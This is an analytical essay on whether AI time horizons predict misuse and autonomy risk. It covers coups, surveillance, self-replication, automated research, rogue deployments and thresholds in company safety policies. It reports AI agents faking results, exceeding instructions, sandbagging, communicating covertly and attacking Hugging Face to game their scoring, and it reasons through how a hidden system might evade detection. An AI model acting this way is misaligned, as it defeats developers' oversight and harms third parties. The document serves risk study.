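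Because of the 1/f limit, short, checked steps wouldn't serve such a plot. Ten plotters who wanted AI to replace 10,000 soldiers and officials would have one hour of their own time for every thousand hours of AI work. If checking takes 6 minutes for each hour of work, checking everything would take a thousand people. They would see what was happening, and any of them could refuse to go on. Checked steps would therefore bring back the accomplices the plotters wanted to do without. In this kind of misuse, unlike fraud or a single attack, long unattended work may be essential.

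Much official work is short and repetitive, so a model could do it unattended without a long horizon. Holding on to power against people who resist probably requires a long horizon, because each decision depends on earlier ones and opponents adapt. METR's finding that models judge poorly when work has no checkable answer suggests that AI that could do this is still some way off.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, but governments have begun to replace some of the people they once needed for repression. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. This person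 had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the system that compiles files on individuals. Someone on a team of engineers might have objected to that or told a journalist.

A model can refuse too. Claude turned down some of the worst requests in Anthropic's surveillance cases, including help with covert interrogation, but it did much of the other work. A model's refusals also protect less against a coup than people's refusals do, because some of the most likely plotters run the projects that train the models and could remove the refusals.

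The armed forces are the part of the state that a coup plotter can least do without. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because a plotter could seize control of them through an insider, a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack. The plotter's own model might then need only a short horizon, since the captured forces could already operate alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that avoiding a worldwide nuclear war in the past required human control, and asks whether military AI could leave room for the kind of disobedience that this involved.

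Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* observes that people who rely on AI to seize power can't easily use other people to control it, so they might make it easy for the AI to take power for itself. This risk gives a cautious plotter good reason to hesitate, but it is less likely to deter someone who is reckless or sure that the system is loyal.

### Who lacks labour, patience or trusted helpers

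AI could also help an extremist find accomplices. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes a Malaysian member of the Islamic State who built a following on Facebook and Telegram through personal contact, which takes a lot of work and is hard to expand. Yeo worries that AI agents could look for vulnerable people and befriend many of them at once. He found no evidence that anyone had yet organised chatbots to do this, and agents would first need accounts on platforms that can block them.

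Anthropic found that an operator who spoke no Arabic had used Claude for several days to try to recruit informants in Syria. The operator approached people who might have access to Uyghur fighters and offered some of them money for information. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Without it, the operator would have needed an interpreter willing to join in the deception. Each message was again a short task, so a model can replace a trusted specialist even if it can't work unattended for long.

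How much an attacker gains from saved labour depends on what they already have. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, classifies attackers by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Zhang also uses the term "time horizon", but for how long a person pursues a harmful aim, including preparation, which ranges from less than a day to more than six months.

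Planning times for past plots vary widely, and many attackers are evidently willing to spend months on a plan. Zhang uses a study of terrorism in the United States between 1980 and 2016, with usable dates for 272 cases. About 5% of the plots took less than a day to plan, and one in five took no more than ten days. By Zhang's quartile figures, half took longer than 95 days and a quarter longer than 285. These figures are approximate, because the same passage also gives a range that would make the plots shorter.

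Patient attackers don't always have more helpers than impatient ones. One of Zhang's two invented examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for months with access to a university laboratory. The other is a gang of five criminals who want to finish within a week. Zhang suggests testing whether a model can help the researcher plan, since the researcher already has the expertise, and whether it can supply the knowledge the gang lacks. A shortage of working hours isn't the only obstacle in either example, or clearly the main one.

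By a rough calculation, a longer horizon would save weeks for one person working part-time but only about two days for a full-time team. If a project would take an expert 1,000 hours, splits perfectly, and needs 6 minutes for each check, then by the formula for split work, a model with a 2-hour horizon would leave the operator about 94 hours of checking, and one with an 8-hour horizon about 24. With the longer horizon, someone with ten spare hours a week would finish in two and a half weeks instead of nine. Five people working full-time would finish in half a day instead of two and a half days.

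Both save three quarters of their labour, but the group could easily have supplied the missing hours. So could a patient individual, since nine weeks is shorter than many of the plots in Zhang's data. This is a strong argument against the idea that a long horizon makes previously impossible attacks possible. Where the steps can be split and checked, it mostly saves time, and that decides whether someone acts at all only for individuals and small groups with few free hours or little persistence.

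The reply is weaker for people who can't judge the steps. Longer plots are also more likely to be discovered. If the police have a 2% chance of discovering a plot each week, the risk of discovery is 17% over nine weeks of work and 5% over two and a half. A person has many chances to lose interest or reconsider during ninety hours of tedious checking. Someone acting on impulse can currently attempt only what is quick and simple. A model that finished long projects alone could change that, but no study has tested whether it would.

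Large organisations also gain from longer horizons when a harm grows with the number of targets. A government with a thousand analysts can have each one watch more people, and it may already have the data, money and legal cover that a lone stalker lacks. Individuals may see the greatest change in what they can do, while most of the additional harm still comes from organisations that were already powerful.

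Heads of state who want to stay in office illegally have plenty of staff and can afford to wait. They may lack people who will obey an unlawful order, and a group can't make up for that by being patient or working longer hours.

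## Autonomy risks: when no person is there to split and check the work

An AI system acting against the people who run it would have nobody to plan the project, catch bad work and ask for another try, as the museum curator does. The spies and criminals who used Claude did much the same work, or wrote software to do it. Without that help, a system would have to keep a long project going by itself, so a long time horizon looks essential.

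A system that its own developer wants to stop would also have to hide from the people who own its computers. An attacker's model has to get past the victim's defences, but its operator opens the account, pays for the computing and isn't trying to catch it. Mistakes would be much more serious for the system hiding from its developer, because one failed step may expose the whole plan. If each of 40 steps had an independent 2% chance of attracting notice, the plan would stay secret 45% of the time. At 5% a step, it would stay secret only 13% of the time.

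These demands are probably heaviest for a system that tries to spread from computer to computer and lightest for one that sabotages work its developer assigned it.

### Surviving and spreading without permission

To replicate itself, a model would have to obtain a copy of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), find computers to run them on, start the copy and keep it running. AISI tests these stages with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Those results are over a year old, and current models would presumably do better.

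Each test covers one component of replication, in a simplified form and a controlled setting. AISI therefore concludes that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but that passing them all doesn't prove a model can. In a real attempt, the model would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the four stages, it would get through all of them about 13% of the time. The 2025 models were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at starting copies on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged these models unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world.

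Even the early stages may be much harder outside a test. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. A copy that had to pay for its own computers would need to earn enough to cover them every month.

Keeping a copy running also differs from the tasks METR uses to measure horizons, because it has no end and other people are trying to prevent it. If the computers' owners had a 5% chance of finding the copy each day, it would have only a 21% chance of surviving a month, however well it did its other work.

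A model could persist by copying itself, even if each copy ran only briefly. The population can grow if each copy starts more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. The model would then need to be reliable only over one round of copying, which might be far shorter than the time the population survived. Short loops similarly kept the GTG-20006 espionage campaign going. But defenders who had caught one copy would know what to look for, and might find all the others in a single search.

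There was also "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, according to AISI, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

### Automating AI research

AI companies want their models to do AI research, so this risk begins with people allowing the work and giving plenty of help with it. Many of these companies are pursuing what Fortune (2026) describes as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. The danger is that models might improve faster than people can check them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company doesn't yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace.

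OpenAI also says that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which according to Fortune would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Such a system would take over much of what the curator does.

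For now, people still do most of the splitting and checking. In the six months before OpenAI published its figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. Because this counts only successes, the share of all such tasks that agents completed alone was less than half the success rate. If 80% of the tasks succeeded, for example, agents completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks, and an intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to a rescue.

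The people giving this help have little time for each agent. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour, and a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote, so the division of labour resembled that of the GTG-1002 campaign.

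Models have improved fastest at research that someone else has specified. In one test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at the company as Claude produces more code. The curator has the same problem with forty hours of output. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, let models do more of the reviewing, or have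 people read less of the code, but the last two would leave more of the work unchecked by people.

The risk may grow well before people stop intervening. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk assessment for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR has since studied research at Anthropic in detail, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

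In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So research seems to have sped up a good deal while people were still setting priorities and stepping in to help. As long as they do, their own pace limits how much faster it can go (Amdahl's law again), and a shortage of computing power could slow it sooner. A longer horizon eases the human limit by reducing people's share of the work. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge that extrapolation.

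### Sabotage from inside an organisation

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents could act against the companies that build them by starting a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these limits may no longer hold.

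For the study, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a Claude model working against the company. 80,000 Hours reports that he estimated Anthropic would catch such a model within a few days, or weeks at most. By then, the model might have taken small steps that made later sabotage easier, but the company would find and undo most of them.

To last longer, a rogue agent would have to get many steps right in a row without one catastrophic mistake. Skill at long tasks, which a time horizon measures, does not seem to be enough for this. METR found that the agents in its study could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one test, Anthropic's best internal models tried to tell 16 effective strategies for getting around the company's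 oversight from 16 ineffective ones, and scored close to chance.

The difference probably comes from feedback. A model writing software can test its work and try again, but one hiding from investigators may learn of a mistake only when they shut it down. METR's headline horizons come mostly from checkable tasks, so they probably overstate how long a model could keep a secret project going. Even for autonomy risk, then, a long horizon isn't enough, and ranking models by horizon could fail to reflect the abilities that matter most.

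Whether models would attempt a long secret project is a separate question. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But when METR published its May findings, it knew of no agent that, outside an artificial scenario, had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Most of the misbehaviour served the agent's current task, and so required no long-term plan.

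### Harm that takes one step

Some sabotage would not require a secret project. A model that writes software for its developer already has permission to work on the code, and it gets the same help that the curator gives. It could do weeks of honest work and add only one harmful line.

Checking every piece protects less against deliberate faults than against accidental ones, which the curator's checks are meant to find. Even if she misses only one accidental fault in a hundred, she might miss many that a model had deliberately put where she was unlikely to look. The calculations for split work assume that the model isn't trying to deceive the person who checks its work.

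Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, can be just as brief. A few deliberately wrong answers in a safety test might lead a developer to release a model without the right safeguards. AISI confirmed that some models can sandbag subtly when told to, and says that automated monitors are easier to fool on more complex tasks. In its tests, AISI had not detected any model sandbagging without such an instruction.

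A short act does lasting harm only if nobody notices in time or nobody can undo it. A bad line of code that a reviewer finds on Friday takes the company a few hours to fix, but it could be disastrous if it took effect on Thursday and controlled something irreversible. The damage one step can do therefore depends mainly on what the organisation has let the model control, which has no fixed relation to how long the model can work unattended. The two are probably linked indirectly, because organisations give bigger jobs and wider permissions to models that can work for longer.

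### When copies help one another

An AI system with no human helper may still get help from other AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their examination of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

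The agents' attack on Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised this. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents divided the work much as a company might. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. Agents also checked one another's results. Hundreds turned to the attack on Hugging Face only after a second agent had reproduced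 an important early finding.

Wijk and colleagues think that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. One agent couldn't have done some experiments alone, because they required an agent to wreck its own task to produce information that only the others could use. The shared board also kept a record that outlasted any one run. Copies of a model can therefore do part of the curator's job, and the time horizon METR measures on one agent at a time may understate what a thousand agents can do together.

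But the group didn't find the general method it was looking for during the period the investigators studied, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at once, including those of every central attack coordinator the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because it had produced little that helped with the scoring.

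The agents also shared a false assumption, and adding more similar models doesn't correct that kind of mistake. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they had a universal way to cheat within four hours but didn't use it because they assumed that the scoring would examine how they had reached their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past an obstacle that didn't exist, and they didn't discover the mistake by checking one another.

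The incident also lasted longer than METR's May findings might suggest. The main message board opened on 8 July, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI has since said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May. But METR's conclusion was about hiding from a company that was actively investigating, and for much of this time OpenAI apparently didn't know there was anything to investigate.

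### Help from people who don't know what they are helping with

A rogue system might also get people to do the steps it couldn't do itself. For example, 80,000 Hours points out that two users have to approve access to a model's weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a model with one employee's permissions would still have to persuade someone else. The persuasion experiments and the dating apps described earlier suggest that models could be good at this. In both cases, though, people had set the models to work and chosen whom they talked to, while the agents in the Hugging Face incident recruited one another.

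A person who has been fooled is much less useful than the curator. Someone who believes they are doing an ordinary paid job may do a good job of delivering a parcel or signing a form. But because they don't know about the larger plan, they can't notice that it is failing or suggest a better one. The system would still have to plan the project, decide which pieces to hand out and judge the results, and agents in METR's study were weak at that kind of strategic judgement. Each person it approached might also become suspicious and report it.

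A willing accomplice who knew the plan could do everything an operator does, so the AI would need far less ability of its own. It would also be hard to say which was using the other.

### Whether misuse and misalignment converge

Some researchers have concluded from cases like this that the usual categories aren't very useful. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) contrasts misuse with misalignment, in which the AI wanted the bad outcome and its creators didn't. Grace thinks the distinction helps less with specific scenarios. For instance, AI might give a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they don't care about.

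In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his earlier research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) goes further and proposes dropping the distinction. He argues that as long as AI systems are tools, a person has to use them to do harm, but once they are agents, misusing one will mean telling it to go and do something by itself. After that, events will look much the same as if the AI had decided to act without being told. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that threat models should be built around it.

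He supports this by pointing to similarities between the defences. Companies need much the same systems to monitor what users ask for and what models do. Detecting a model that will abruptly change its aims is technically similar to detecting a backdoor that someone has planted. A message from one model that causes another to do harm poses a similar problem to a person talking a model out of its safeguards.

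Ngo thinks the wrongdoer's power matters more to governments than whether the case is misuse or misalignment. Biological weapons call for different policies when terrorists have them than when a state does, although both cases count as misuse. Likewise, a misaligned model on one remote server is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military. He suggests the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He thinks outsiders usually don't need to know which members are in charge.

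Events since 2024 partly support him. In RAND's second study of cyberattacks, models worked almost unaided from simple instructions, which is very close to what he described. But the study's targets were undefended, and people directed several of the most serious real break-ins step by step.

Even if Ngo is right about defences, a competent operator changes which abilities a model needs. If the operator can check its work, the model mostly has to know the subject and give sound answers to short requests. Without such an operator, it also has to plan, recover from its own errors, find resources and stay hidden from its developer. A person who gives one instruction and walks away still makes a large difference, because that person provides the account and the money and won't report the model.

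It made little difference to Hugging Face whether a criminal had sent the 700 agents or nobody had, because the company had to cut them off either way. The distinction matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a model that couldn't avoid its developer's detection for a week might still give excellent advice to someone who didn't need to avoid it.

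## Whether a horizon can warn of misuse that does not depend on it

A long time horizon could be a warning sign of misuse even if attackers never left a model unattended. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Similarly, training that gives a model more knowledge and better reasoning may both let it finish longer tasks and improve the short answers an attacker would ask for. If so, a regulator could monitor the horizon, which costs much less than running a laboratory trial.

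### The common-cause argument

Ord's constant-hazard formula shows how one improvement could have both effects. If a model becomes a quarter as likely to make a fatal error in each minute of work, its horizon rises from 2 hours to 8, and its chance of getting a ten-minute step right rises from 94% to nearly 99%. The museum curator could then hand over bigger pieces of work and would send back fewer of the small ones.

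The next such improvement would raise the horizon from 8 hours to 32, but it would raise the success rate on a ten-minute step only from 98.6% to 99.6%. Horizons can therefore keep rising after short answers have almost stopped improving. An attacker whose questions an older model already answers well gains little from a newer one, unless the newer one provides information the older one couldn't.

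A horizon can also rise without any change in the model's knowledge. In Lyptus Research's tests, a larger token budget more than tripled the cyber horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex. The extra tokens added nothing to the model's knowledge of biology. A better scaffold could presumably have the same effect. Refusals also weaken the link between horizon and misuse, because if two models have the same horizon and knowledge, the one that refuses most dangerous requests is less useful to an attacker.

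Horizons may not predict other abilities among models released around the same time, just as foot size doesn't predict reading ability among children of the same age. A model from 2023 is worse at nearly everything than one from 2026, so almost any two measures of ability will rise together over those years. But a developer has to decide about a new model whose rivals are only a few months older.

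Suppose that horizon and uplift had a correlation of 0.95 across all models since 2023, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among recent models whose horizons varied only a fifth as much, the correlation would be about 0.5. A developer that tested only the 10% of these recent models with the longest horizons would miss about two thirds of the 10% that gave the most uplift. Even if the correlation among recent models were 0.8, the developer would miss 44%. These correlations are invented, and the calculation assumes that both measures follow a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale for horizons). The real correlation is unknown because the biology and cyberattack trials didn't measure uplift separately for a range of models.

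In cybersecurity, a longer horizon may itself make misuse easier, as well as reflecting general ability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into specially prepared systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI linked its models' growing cyber ability partly to their ability to work alone for longer, which makes brute-force attacks easier. A model that can keep trying will sometimes get in where a single good answer would not. A longer horizon has no such direct effect on laboratory work, where a person has to make the attempts. The horizon could therefore be a fair warning of cyberattacks but a poor one of biological misuse.

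Other general measures rely on the same argument. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all companies share capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

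Perplexity has one advantage over a horizon as a sign of misuse. The kind of knowledge used in short answers helps a model predict text, and perplexity doesn't depend on how long the model may run. But it has serious weaknesses. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. In any case, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first shared threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, not on misuse.

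### How developers word their thresholds

AI companies mostly don't define misuse by how long a model can work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Three of the most detailed policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Their levels for weapons describe the help a model could give people, while their highest levels for AI research describe work a model could do without them.

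| Company | A level for weapons | A level for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "fully automated AI R&D" |
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors uplift" | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" |

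"Counterfactual" refers to what the person could have done otherwise. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. A model could reach any of the three weapons levels by giving only short answers.

The division is less clear elsewhere. OpenAI's higher level for biology, Critical, covers a model that either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Only the second would require the model to work alone. In AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's lower level, High, by helping people as much as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher would.

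Cyber thresholds are the main exception. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. It can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, "given only a high level desired goal". The Frontier Model Forum quotes a similar threshold from Meta, the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected company network. Amazon's threshold instead covers helping a moderately skilled person, and Google's again refers to "uplift". Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

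Cyber policies probably mention unattended work because a model can carry out an intrusion itself, and because a company can test this without recruiting attackers. Supervised attacks are not necessarily less harmful, as several of Anthropic's cases showed.

The idea closest to a time horizon in these policies is OpenAI's "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". In April 2025, OpenAI separated it from a broader category called Model Autonomy and made it a research category, meaning the company studies it but has set no threshold for it. OpenAI plans to respond with safeguards against misaligned models, not against malicious users. It worries particularly about a model that combines this ability with strong cyber skills, because such a model might escape the monitoring that OpenAI's other protections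 depend on.

Google's original *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, used the term "Autonomy" for the potential misuse of models that can act flexibly "over long time horizons". The current version has no such misuse level. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse, and puts stealth, situational awareness and the automation of AI research in a separate part.

According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had by October 2024 measured its models' autonomy against a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". The benchmark did not test whether models could help with weapons, and the current table of thresholds does not mention hours.

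Any limit in hours also goes out of date quickly. Going from 2 hours to 8 takes two doublings, or about seven months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If a company revised its policy once a year, its models could go from below that range to above it between revisions.

A measure in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by METR, requires companies that sign to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A time horizon would meet these requirements, but the measure does not require one. METR's tasks include no laboratory biology, so a company that used its headline figure as a biological tier would be relying entirely on the common-cause argument.

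Some of this wording may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still applied the existing cyber definition when it classified Astra in September.

### Safeguards and horizons by date

If horizons were a good guide to misuse, one might expect companies to tighten safeguards at roughly similar horizons. Four decisions allow a rough comparison.

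| Date | Decision | Nearest available horizon |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections | Under 2 hours |
| July 2025 | OpenAI rates ChatGPT Agent High in biology | About 3 hours (GPT-5, released in August) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3 Codex as High in cyber | About 3 hours (cyber tasks only) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber | About a working week (second-hand report) |

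ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and security measures against model theft. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 because of the risk from weapons. The horizons come from different task suites and, in one case, a different model, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

The first three decisions were precautionary. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed its threshold, and OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.3 Codex had reached High. OpenAI made a firmer judgement about Astra. Its *Path to Astra* says that, after more tests, the company believes the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The table therefore records when companies became worried enough to act. It can't show when models became dangerous, or that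 longer horizons were the reason.

Even so, the dates are a problem for using one horizon for every kind of misuse. A regulator who required safeguards only at an 8-hour horizon would have waited until early 2026, more than half a year after both biology decisions. That would have been late if the precautions in those decisions were justified, but if they weren't, we can learn little about misuse from the comparison.

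Biology and cybersecurity also moved differently afterwards. The longest horizons had grown at least eightfold since Opus 4, but in September 2026 Anthropic still placed its newest top model between CB-1 and CB-2, its two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The levels are broad, and Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026, so the risk could have risen a good deal without a change of level.

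OpenAI's cyber rating went from High to Critical in about seven months. OpenAI says it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Horizons rose over the same period, but ratings and horizons were bound to agree to some extent, because the Critical threshold is about work without human guidance. We can't infer from this agreement whether a horizon predicts how much a model helps an attacker who supervises it.

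### A miss and a false alarm

Biological design tools are the clearest example of what a horizon would miss. Researchers use these specialised models, trained on biological data such as protein sequences, to predict what a molecule will do or to design a new one. A user enters the data and gets a prediction back. The tool doesn't plan a project or work through a list of instructions, so METR's method can't measure it. A new tool could make dangerous research easier for an expert without changing METR's chart.

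G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, acknowledges in its safety policy, which METR quotes, that there has been less research on evaluating and reducing the risks of these tools. The company says it still needs to develop measures for them.

A general model that can write and run programs could operate a design tool for someone who doesn't know how. In that case, how long the model can work alone might matter. But experts who can already use the tool don't need this help, and they are also the people most likely to get something dangerous out of it.

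The opposite error would be a false alarm about a model that programs very well but knows little about dangerous biology. A developer can try to build such a model by removing texts on the subject from the training data. The model might then complete a week's worth of programming alone and still give a would-be attacker poor advice about a virus. It is unclear how well this filtering works for the most capable agents, so this case is more hypothetical than that of the design tools.

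Filtering also has a weakness, because an operator could give the model the missing papers. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspected after their online biology trial that much of what a model contributes is finding the right literature. If so, an operator who has to find it first gets less from the filtered model. The alarm would be false only for biology, since the same model might be very good at breaking into networks.

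After a false alarm, a developer does some unnecessary testing and may delay a release, while a miss leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. It is therefore reasonable to run further tests when a model has a long horizon, but a short horizon is a bad reason to skip them.

Google already uses general measures in a similar way. It assesses each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before the first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it uses factors such as the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores to judge whether its abilities have changed enough to matter. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar sequence, with the computing power used in training as the first signal and a comparison with a reference model as the second. Either process could also include a time horizon.

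Making the horizon a legal limit would be riskier, because companies would then have a reason to manipulate it. A company could lower its model's measured horizon by offering the model with a small token budget or a cap on each run, but the model would still answer an attacker's short questions as well as before.

### Testing people and models on the same tasks

Researchers could measure misuse risk more directly by taking harmless tasks that require work similar to misuse and giving them to people alone, people with a model, and the model alone. The people would have different levels of skill. With enough tasks of different lengths, researchers could fit a curve for each group and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, as METR does for models. The invented results below show what this could reveal.

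| Who does the task | Beginners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| People with the model | 1 hour | 30 hours |
| The model alone | 3 hours | 3 hours |

In this example, the model triples the length of task that beginners can manage, but they would do even better by handing it the whole job, so the model's own horizon is the relevant measure for them. Experts using the model can do tasks ten times as long as it can manage alone, because they know how to split the work and recognise a bad result. Someone who saw only the model's 3-hour horizon would badly underestimate what an expert could do with it.

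Existing studies contain parts of this comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that, on one set of biology questions, the best model did better alone than novices did with models, which resembles the beginners' column. RAND compared people using chatbots in one study with models working almost alone in another, but the second study used newer models. The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did not test a model working alone, which would have achieved nothing without a robot. A model with no horizon at the bench could still give useful advice there, so the model-alone figure is especially misleading for laboratory work.

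Researchers could separate the effect of the horizon from that of knowledge by giving some beginners the model as a chatbot and letting others leave the same model working for hours. If only the second group succeeded, that would be much better evidence than RAND's comparison of old and new models that unattended work matters.

Researchers would also need to know which parts of the work the person did and which the model did. METR's note on the limits of time horizons suggests using detailed records, such as code editor logs or screen recordings, to find out how people divide their time when they work with a model. In a study of misuse, such records could show whether a beginner failed because the model's advice was wrong or because they didn't recognise good advice.

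Companies' thresholds also depend on users' skill levels. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, rates a model Medium if it gives some help to an expert with a known weapon, High if it gives meaningful help to someone with, for example, a science degree, and Critical if it makes the same weapon much easier for a low-skilled person. A trial could be compared directly with these levels if it reported results for each kind of person rather than a single average for everyone.

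Most of the expense comes from the human groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, researchers need about 82 people with the model and 82 without. For three levels of skill, they need nearly 500 people, more than three times as many as in the laboratory trial. Showing that a model helps beginners more than experts takes about twice as many people in each group, if the difference in uplift is also 20 percentage points. Tests of the model alone are cheap to repeat, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so adding tasks is more useful than adding attempts.

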